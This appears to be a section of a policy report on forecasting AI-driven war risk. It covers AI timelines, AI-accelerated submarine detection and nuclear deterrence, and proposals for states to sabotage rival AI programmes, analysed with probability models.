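AI solved one of the problems within about a year of the survey. On September 8, 2026, an internal OpenAI system produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations can develop a singularity, where smooth flow breaks down, in finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated them but did not contribute as subject experts.

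On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. On November 21, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

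These proofs do not show that 60% was a bad forecast. The median expert thought that AI would probably do this by 2040, and that forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16 if the question resolves as yes. An early date does not refute a rate of 6% a year either, because a 6% chance comes up about one time in seventeen.

The date is better evidence of which experts judged the pace correctly. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, which implies a chance of 12% or more each year. Another quarter gave 10% or less, which implies at most 2% each year. A solution in the first year is about six times as likely at 12% as at 2%, so someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now give the faster one a probability of about 86%.

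That calculation is too favourable to the forecasters who expected fast progress, because some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI's abilities. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question resolves as yes only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it waited seven years before awarding its only prize so far. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

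Mayland read these rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no, since the proofs appeared only in 2026. Mayland will then have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw the 2026 proofs but overlooked the waiting period and said 90% would score 0.81, although she had understood AI better than almost anyone.

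In their written reasons, experts with low forecasts often relied on the base rate, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that the field was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Others argued that language models could apply known techniques but not produce the new concepts such problems need.

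Experts with high forecasts instead cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. His claim was a better guide than the base rate, even though he had an obvious interest in making it, many careful forecasters would discount such a claim, and OpenAI reached a solution first. The base rate described how often people had solved the problems without much help from AI, which was no longer the relevant comparison by 2025.

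Forecasters of war face the same difficulty when past base rates may no longer apply, because the people who know most about what AI will soon be able to do often work for the companies that sell it.

### How far the expected dates differ

Expectations about AGI still differ by decades. In April and May 2026 FRI asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional (at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

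Combining the 80% with the dates gives only about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines this as an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower bar than the panel's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

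The researcher Ege Erdil expects AI progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Some of the gap comes from definitions and some from timing, because the panel answered months before the autumn's mathematical results. But the panel's views had been changing slowly before then. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters started lower and raised their average by about twice as much.

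Definitions cannot explain all of the difference. Patel and the median panelist would give a government very different advice about a submarine that enters service in 2035. Patel expects expert-level AI to exist throughout the submarine's service life, while the median panelist thinks such AI will probably arrive late in that period, if at all.

### How an error about AI carries into forecasts of war

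The panel's forecasts show how much the risk of harm depends on how AI capabilities develop. In May and June 2026, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035.

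Most of these events would be far smaller than a war. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

FRI also asked about a catastrophe on the scale used in the 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time it asked the experts to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

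| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two forecasters could accept every number in this table and still disagree about the overall risk. If p is the probability of rapid progress, and for simplicity there is no case between slow and rapid, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%.

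A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance arrives at 3.6%, while one who gives it 70% arrives at 7.6%, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. The assumed speed of progress had a smaller effect on the panel's forecasts of cybercrime. The median expert forecast that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid.

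A mistake about dates can matter just as much. Suppose that once AI reaches some level of ability, it creates a 1% risk of a major war every year. The cumulative risk by 2055 is about 5% if AI reaches that level in 2050, but 22% if it does so in 2030. The 1% is invented, but any forecast that covers a fixed period will depend on the date in this way.

The error also affects several forecasts at once. If separate teams estimating the risks from missile detection, cyberattacks and a race between great powers all expect AI to progress too slowly, they will probably underestimate how soon AI could create each risk. Their mistakes would then add up instead of partly cancelling out, as happened in the 2022 tournament, where one misjudgment about language models made four forecasts wrong.

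Faster AI progress could reduce some dangers by bringing better warning systems and cheaper defences sooner, so a forecaster who underestimates AI could be too pessimistic about some pathways. A forecast of war is easier to use if it gives separate probabilities for slow and rapid progress, as the panel's did. Readers can then weight these by how fast they expect AI to progress, and only the conditional probabilities require expertise in international politics.

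### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it was 20 points in the spring of 2025.

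The questions in Wilson's comparison ran from May to August 2026, so the results concern events within a few months. AI systems may well be useful for questions of that length, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of the summer. In the 2022 tournament, however, the people who were accurate in the short run did not share any particular view of the long run, and no one has shown that AI systems are different, which is a reason for caution about using them for longer questions.

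It would be hard to show this quickly. Tetlock could score his 1997 forecasts fairly in 2022 because the forecasters had not known what would happen. A current AI system has been trained on text about North Korea's nuclear tests and the break-up of Sudan, so its answers to the same questions would be very little evidence of its foresight. Researchers could train a system only on text written before 1997, but it would have much less to learn from than the systems that now do well on Metaculus. Otherwise they will have to record the forecasts AI systems make today and wait as long as Tetlock did.

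## Faster science and the survival of missile submarines

Pruet and three colleagues, all employees of the AI developer OpenAI, describe a pathway that a forecaster can estimate step by step. In their scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing, the technology for finding things underwater, advance ten times faster than before. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress, reaching a level that would otherwise have taken until 2130.

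Navies plan for much slower scientific progress. The United States intends to build 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last one is first deployed, the science will be fifty years beyond the level once expected at its retirement in about 2080. A smaller speed-up would also upset the plan. If AI only doubled the pace from 2030, the science expected in 2080 would arrive in 2055, when the last submarine would have served less than half its planned life.

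### Why hidden submarines matter

An attacker can learn where a country keeps its missile silos and bombers, but loses track of its missile submarines once they leave port and dive. These submarines are therefore the part of a nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. According to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding them as central to deterrence. Hallsjö (2026) writes in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* that a submarine is usually fairly defenceless once an enemy has found it.

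To disarm a missile submarine force, an attacker has to find every submarine at sea at about the same time. Suppose a country has eight at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of locating all eight is 0.9^8, or 43%. Even at 99% for each submarine, there is an 8% chance that at least one escapes, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A breakthrough in sensing would weaken this protection because it would probably work against all eight at once. A country with only one submarine at sea already has much less protection.

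The OpenAI example leads to a greater risk of war only if six things happen:

1. AI greatly speeds up the relevant science.
2. The science produces a usable sensor.
3. The sensor works across an ocean.
4. A state deploys it widely.
5. The other side's countermeasures fail.
6. The other side reacts dangerously.

A forecaster has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened.

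### Whether AI will speed up the science

Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. That is the same tenfold speed-up as in their example, though his company sells AI. They think the case for faster science gets stronger with each day's results, and they wrote this months before AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

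AI's success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well it will improve sensors, because engineers have to test a sensor at sea, whereas a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In an earlier passage quoted by Pruet and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science by making such good predictions from a flawed theory that researchers keep the theory for longer.

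Ocean science also lacks data. A review by Fitzsimmons (2026), *A comprehensive examination of the current AI landscape in ocean sciences*, found that machine learning is good at predicting surface currents and reconstructing conditions below the surface. This could help navies, since temperature and salinity change how sound travels. But researchers have few measurements from the deep ocean, and models often work badly outside the area their data came from. Even with better AI, researchers would need to send out ships and instruments to collect more data.

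Pruet and colleagues concede that they have very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. A forecaster could therefore defend giving this step a probability as low as 30% or as high as 80%.

### From a better sensor to a searchable ocean

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, because sound travels further underwater than light or radar waves. The engineer David Stupples argues that AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines with few places to hide. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the US Navy has already tried out AI-powered sonar in a multinational exercise in the Pacific.

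The best evidence on the other side is Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which covers quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, offered a real improvement, and a gradual one. He concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. This is strong evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the effects of a century of progress.

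A larger advance in submarine detection could come from magnetic sensors. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can pick up very small disturbances, but they need extreme cold. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is beginning to help the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though no one has confirmed a breakthrough. Even a breakthrough would extend detection range only modestly, because the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect a hull only ten times farther away, and natural magnetic noise would shorten that range.

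Hallsjö's calculations show how much harder it is to search an ocean than a strait. A submarine's reactor gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through water so easily that no submarine can hide them. They also pass through detectors, which register almost none of them. A 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register an average of 1.61 antineutrinos from a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor, plus 0.11 background events over the same six hours. If operators raised the alarm at two or more events, their chance of catching the submarine would be

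1 − e^(−1.72) × (1 + 1.72) = 51%.

The gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom is about 800 kilometres wide. Hallsjö estimates that the same performance there would take about 133 detectors, weighing 2.7 million tonnes in total. Each would have a 0.55% chance of a false alarm in any six hours, so together they would produce about three false alarms a day. A submarine could also slow down, and in Hallsjö's main model, halving its speed removes three quarters of the signal. Faster science could make detectors cheaper but could not change how often antineutrinos interact with matter.

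To threaten a missile submarine, a navy must do more than find it once. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says the navy must keep sensors where the submarine is likely to operate, share their data quickly, recognise it as a missile submarine and track it until a weapon arrives. Communication is a weak point. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that basic physics limits communication with underwater drones at a distance. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), which Jones wrote with David Victor, concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent", though only "for now".

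### Deployment and countermeasures

Governments want better ways to find submarines. Schuler (2026) reports in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* that Britain is investing £90 million in underwater drones, sensors and AI. Horowitz (2026), the director of Perry World House and one of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed, told a US congressional commission that China is expanding its undersea forces to undermine American superiority.

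Building the equipment has been slow. O'Connor reports that the Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years late, and that another drone, the Manta Ray, should be operational in about a decade. A study from the Hoover Institution suggests that underwater drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s. The last Columbia-class submarines would still be nearly new then.

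Submarines can also adapt. Clark (2023), in *The US submarine force should be silent no more*, proposes that they hide by generating noise to confuse their hunters. Faster science should help submarines as well as their hunters, and Pruet and colleagues themselves list better stealth materials among the advances AI might bring. The Hoover study forecasts that the contest between the two will continue for decades.

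However, the two sides may not be able to adapt at the same speed. A navy can update the software in a sensor network within months, but a submarine keeps the same hull for about forty years. Its crew can change its routes and use new decoys, but deeper changes require a new submarine. If AI brings advances to both sides in quick succession, the hunters could have an advantage for several years before the hiders catch up.

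### How a rival might react

A state that learned its submarines were no longer safe could build more of them, keep them close to home under the protection of its other forces, or put more missiles on mobile launchers on land. These steps need not alarm its rivals much, but they take years. Mobile launchers may not be safe either. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that AI could help track those too.

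A government can adopt a policy of launching on warning, or automate part of the launch decision, much faster than it can build submarines. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second-strike capability have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. By the same logic, a state that lost this confidence would have more reason to take such risks. It might also be tempted to attack before its rival finished building the sensor network.

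### What the chain adds up to

Suppose a forecaster considers this evidence and decides that each step has a probability somewhere between 30% and 80%, given the steps before it. If she leaves out the rival's reaction for now, five steps remain, and together they end with submarines losing their ability to hide. The lowest and highest results are

0.3^5 = 0.24% and 0.8^5 = 33%.

The highest is about 135 times the lowest. Adding the rival's reaction, with the same limits, gives a range from 0.07% to 26%.

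More research on one step would help her less than she might expect. The table shows how the range for the five steps changes when she learns the exact probability of one.

| What she learns | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% | 33% |
| One step has a probability of 55% | 0.45% | 23% |
| One step is certain | 0.81% | 41% |
| One step has a probability of 1% | 0.008% | 0.41% |

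If she learned for certain that AI would speed up the science, the highest result would still be about 51 times the lowest, and the gap between them would grow from 33 to 40 percentage points. Only finding that a step is almost impossible would resolve much of her uncertainty, because no discovery about one step could make the whole chain likely. Research into physical limits is therefore especially valuable. If physicists showed that no sensor could ever search an ocean, for example, this pathway would be almost impossible however capable AI became.

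The full range is also somewhat misleading, because she would reach either end only if she were wrong in the same direction about all five steps. If every value from 30% to 80% is equally likely for each step, and her errors are independent, the average result is 0.55^5, or 5%, and about nine in ten results lie between 1.5% and 11%.

Her errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because several of the steps depend on how capable AI becomes. This makes results near either end of the range more likely, although AI that also helped submarines hide would offset part of the effect.

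The number of steps she divides the chain into also affects the result. Suppose she gives one step 60%, then splits it into two smaller steps and gives each of them 60%. The combined figure falls to 36%, although nothing in the world has changed. To stay consistent, she would have to give each smaller step about 77%. People who don't make this adjustment can make almost any danger look negligible by splitting it into enough steps.

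### Routes the chain leaves out

A low figure for this chain does not mean that second-strike capability is safe, because destroying all of a rival's weapons in a first strike is only one way to undermine it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani describes two other broad approaches. An attacker could try to cut the links between leaders and their submarines, or to shoot down the missiles after launch.

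An attacker may not need a better sensor to find the submarines. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". If an AI system could work out a submarine's likely position from past patrols, supply orders and crew movements, the physics of the ocean would protect it much less. A government might also react dangerously if it wrongly believed that its rival could find its submarines, even if none of the earlier steps had happened.

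Suppose the sensor route has a 5% chance of making submarines vulnerable, and three other routes that the forecaster did not consider have a 4% chance each. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95 × 0.96^3 = 16%.

These figures are invented, but leaving out a real route always makes the estimate too low. A forecaster cannot tell how much too low without knowing which routes she has missed.

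### Whether slow adoption will limit the effect

Many experts think armed forces will absorb AI too slowly for an abrupt change of this kind. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared the problem to being offered a feast when "your jaw is wired shut".

*For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that new technologies need huge infrastructure and investment, and then a long process of failure and revision. It adds that AI has to work with the people who use it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after user error combined with poor interface design in its combat system. A submarine-detection network that gave several false alarms a day could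 similarly mislead its users.

Kapoor and colleagues make the most recent version of the argument. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Sea trials and naval procurement could similarly delay a new sensor. But Kapoor and colleagues do not regard such delays as fixed. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and a navy that feared falling behind would ask the same about its sea trials.

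Pruet and colleagues reply that much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive is now over whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. Slow institutions may therefore increase the danger, because the state that needs to protect its submarines is also slow. They point to encryption as a precedent. In 1994 a mathematician showed that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, and about two decades passed before the US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements.

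The outcome depends on which side is slower. Suppose a workable sensor appears in 2040, and one country needs 15 years to deploy it across an ocean. A rival that can field a new generation of submarines or missiles in ten years stays safe, while one that needs 25 years is exposed for a decade. Slow deployment of the sensor makes the world safer only if the rival uses the time to update its forces.

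The reply also assumes that far more capable AI will arrive within ten years, but many serious forecasters expect it to take much longer. A sensor that appeared in the 2060s would threaten submarines that navies have not designed yet, and their designers would have time to prepare for it.

### The OpenAI authors' own conclusion

Pruet and colleagues conclude that the range of uncertainty about AI is now "so large as to be unhelpful". They consider this unusual because, although lasers and hypersonic missiles are also unpredictable, nobody seriously debates whether those will let small groups undermine states. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

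The interviews are good evidence that senior officials are unsure, but they give little help in judging who is right. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking with them, including former White House and Pentagon officials, leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories and OpenAI's own chief economist. They report selected remarks, but no probability estimates from the interviewees that others could later score.

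Their employer, OpenAI, also has an interest in the matter, because it sells AI and benefits if governments believe that AI will transform military science. The paper also gives AI laboratories an important part in the research it recommends. But Pruet held similar views before joining OpenAI. In November 2025, while a researcher at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Pruet wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* with two colleagues (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). It argued that AI could invalidate the assumptions behind present defences and that the existing US defence programme could not preserve security by itself.

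Pruet and colleagues worry that governments will put off expensive changes until scientists agree, and that the present calm may be "a period of false stability". Acting too early would also be harmful, because a government that cut its submarine force for fear of a sensor that may be physically impossible would weaken its own second-strike capability.

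## Preventive attacks on a rival's AI programme

A state that expects AI to expose its submarines, or otherwise leave it at a rival's mercy, could attack the rival's AI programme before that happens. Its decision would depend on what its leaders think AI is about to become, so publishing a forecast of AI's effects may change the chance of war. Tetlock's study did not have this problem, since the forecasts his anonymous participants made in 1997 did not lead any country to test a nuclear weapon.

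### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal on this subject is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Other great powers would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to giving a state such control, and the threat could persuade the project's government to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

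The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on acting before a rival becomes too strong rather than on a promise to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotage could start with covert interference in an AI system's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

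For the threat to work, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because security at most AI companies is lax and intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on them. Rivals must also be able to damage the project. The most advanced AI needs chips from a fragile supply chain and data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Finally, rivals need time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the greatest danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, but they think this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time for sabotage.

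### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple model shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose the leaders of a lagging state think there is a chance p that their rival will gain a decisive advantage, which would cost them a loss L. If an attack would certainly prevent this, and its cost is C, including the risk of retaliation, they gain by attacking when

p × L > C.

If C is one fifth of L, they attack when p is above 20%. A covert cyberattack for which C is only one fiftieth of L would look worthwhile when p is above 2%, so we should expect sabotage to start long before missile strikes.

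Nobody seems to have asked experts for p directly, but their published views fall on both sides of 20%. RAND and Perry World House commissioned a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block all its missiles. He reasons that the attacker could not test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A leader who agreed with him would put p near zero even if AGI were imminent.

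Miles Brundage, another contributor, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A leader who believed this, and thought such computers had a one-in-four chance of giving a rival dominance, would have a p of 25%.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack severely enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if China attacks. Together these give about a 25% chance that deterrence works as the proposal describes. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

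The model leaves out two facts that make an attack less attractive. First, an attack may fail. If it has only a 50% chance of working, p must exceed 40% to justify it. Second, the lagging state can wait. Suppose p is 25% and the state will learn within a year whether the danger is real. Attacking now means a loss of 0.2L. If the state waits and can still attack in time, it takes that loss only if the danger is real, so its expected loss is 0.05L. Waiting is better unless a real danger has more than a 75% chance of becoming unstoppable within the year.

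### Gradual, abrupt and uneven growth

Whether a state can safely wait before attacking depends on how AI capabilities grow. If growth is gradual, a small lead may never give anyone a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) imagines AI passing through a series of capability levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Lagging states can also steal or copy the leading models. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) describes China as only about six months behind the United States, with AI advancing at a manageable pace.

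Abrupt growth would make the same six months far more dangerous. If automated research made progress ten times faster in the leading country alone, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this possibility and point out that most of the leading AI companies plan for it. But growth can also be too fast for deterrence. Delaney notes that China might not recognise a very sudden leap until it was too late to respond. The threat of sabotage therefore works best if AI improves fast enough to frighten rivals but slowly enough for them to notice in time.

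An abrupt leap in AI would not necessarily make the country that achieved it dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves, the greater the risk that no government keeps control of it.

Uneven growth in AI abilities is harder to interpret. Brundage's forecast for 2027 leaves out robotics. An AI system that was very good at finding software flaws but couldn't help in a factory might give a country powerful cyberweapons without large numbers of drones. A foreign government that sees AI prove famous mathematical conjectures can't tell from this whether weapons research will speed up next. It may overestimate p because the most visible abilities are also the most impressive.

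Growth may be uneven between countries too. China can hope to catch up with the United States, which gives it a reason to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### How a forecast can change the risk

Suppose a leader thinks p is 10% and then reads a persuasive forecast that AI will soon give one country an abrupt advantage. If she thinks such a forecast is three times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it is not, p rises to 25%. An attack with losses of one fifth of L now looks worthwhile to her, although nothing about AI has changed.

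If the leading state notices that a rival is preparing an attack, it may hide its data centres or work faster, and both would give the rival more reason to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the belief in a race to AGI could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published many of their best models.

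The same problem arises in Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of what might tempt states to start such a war. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the study that an attack is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, which makes it less obvious that experts should explain AI's potential to them. RAND itself thinks uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

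A warning can also prevent what it predicts. A government that learns how much its rivals fear its AI project might slow the project down or accept inspections. If no attack followed, the warning would look mistaken. In 1963, Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His warning may have proved wrong partly because alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

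Which effect wins may depend on what the forecast is about. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two states that have agreed to limit their AI programmes. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating pays only when

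W × (1 − d) × w > 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W and 10% for d. With these values, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning to have reason to cheat. A warning that raised d to one third would remove the incentive, even for a state certain to win. A forecast that superintelligence brings world dominance would strengthen the incentive by raising W. If W were 2, with d still at 10%, a 56% chance of winning would be enough.

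*Superintelligence Strategy* warns both that a state might use AI to dominate the world and that it might lose control of the AI. Fear of catastrophe gives the leading state a reason to slow down, but it also gives other states another reason to attack if the leader carries on.

Some writers think governments and campaigners could try to change such beliefs. Delaney suggests that people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race could work to raise China's concern about the dangers of racing. If a forecast were published for that purpose, readers would have to allow for its persuasive aim when judging its accuracy.

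### Objections to the sabotage proposal

A dangerous AI project may be much harder to detect than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could build data centres underground or spread its computing across many sites, and that rivals might misjudge an AI system's military value even if they knew where it was. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that would rather prevent advanced AI altogether, adds that developers often cannot predict their own models' abilities. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

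Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposal. That is true, but it does not explain how a threat could deter a project that rivals cannot see.

A state also has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. If its rivals waited until the fleet was running, their attack might come too late.

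Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because attackers may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

Sabotage might also only slow a project down, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last undamaged one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's critique describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but this never stopped either side's AI development. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by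 Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that the threat of sabotage also gives a state little reason to stop its project, since a state that stops loses the project anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state. It could push that state towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and give governments a few more years to set up inspections. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, but a delay is worth less to the attacker than stopping the programme. If sabotage lowered p only from 25% to 15%, it would reduce the attacker's expected loss by 0.1L, half of what the attacker would lose by attacking in the earlier example.

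The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training a very advanced system there. They expect this danger to grow if AI projects learn to resist cyberattacks, because missiles might then be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with minor sabotage, to give the other side a chance to back down, and to keep discussing what each will not tolerate. They also say that critics blame their proposal for risks that any race would create.

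Their reply would be convincing if leaders were equally ready to attack with or without a declared policy of sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of such attacks as they come to understand the danger. If that happened, the proposal would have helped to change how states behave, and some of the resulting risk would not have existed without it.

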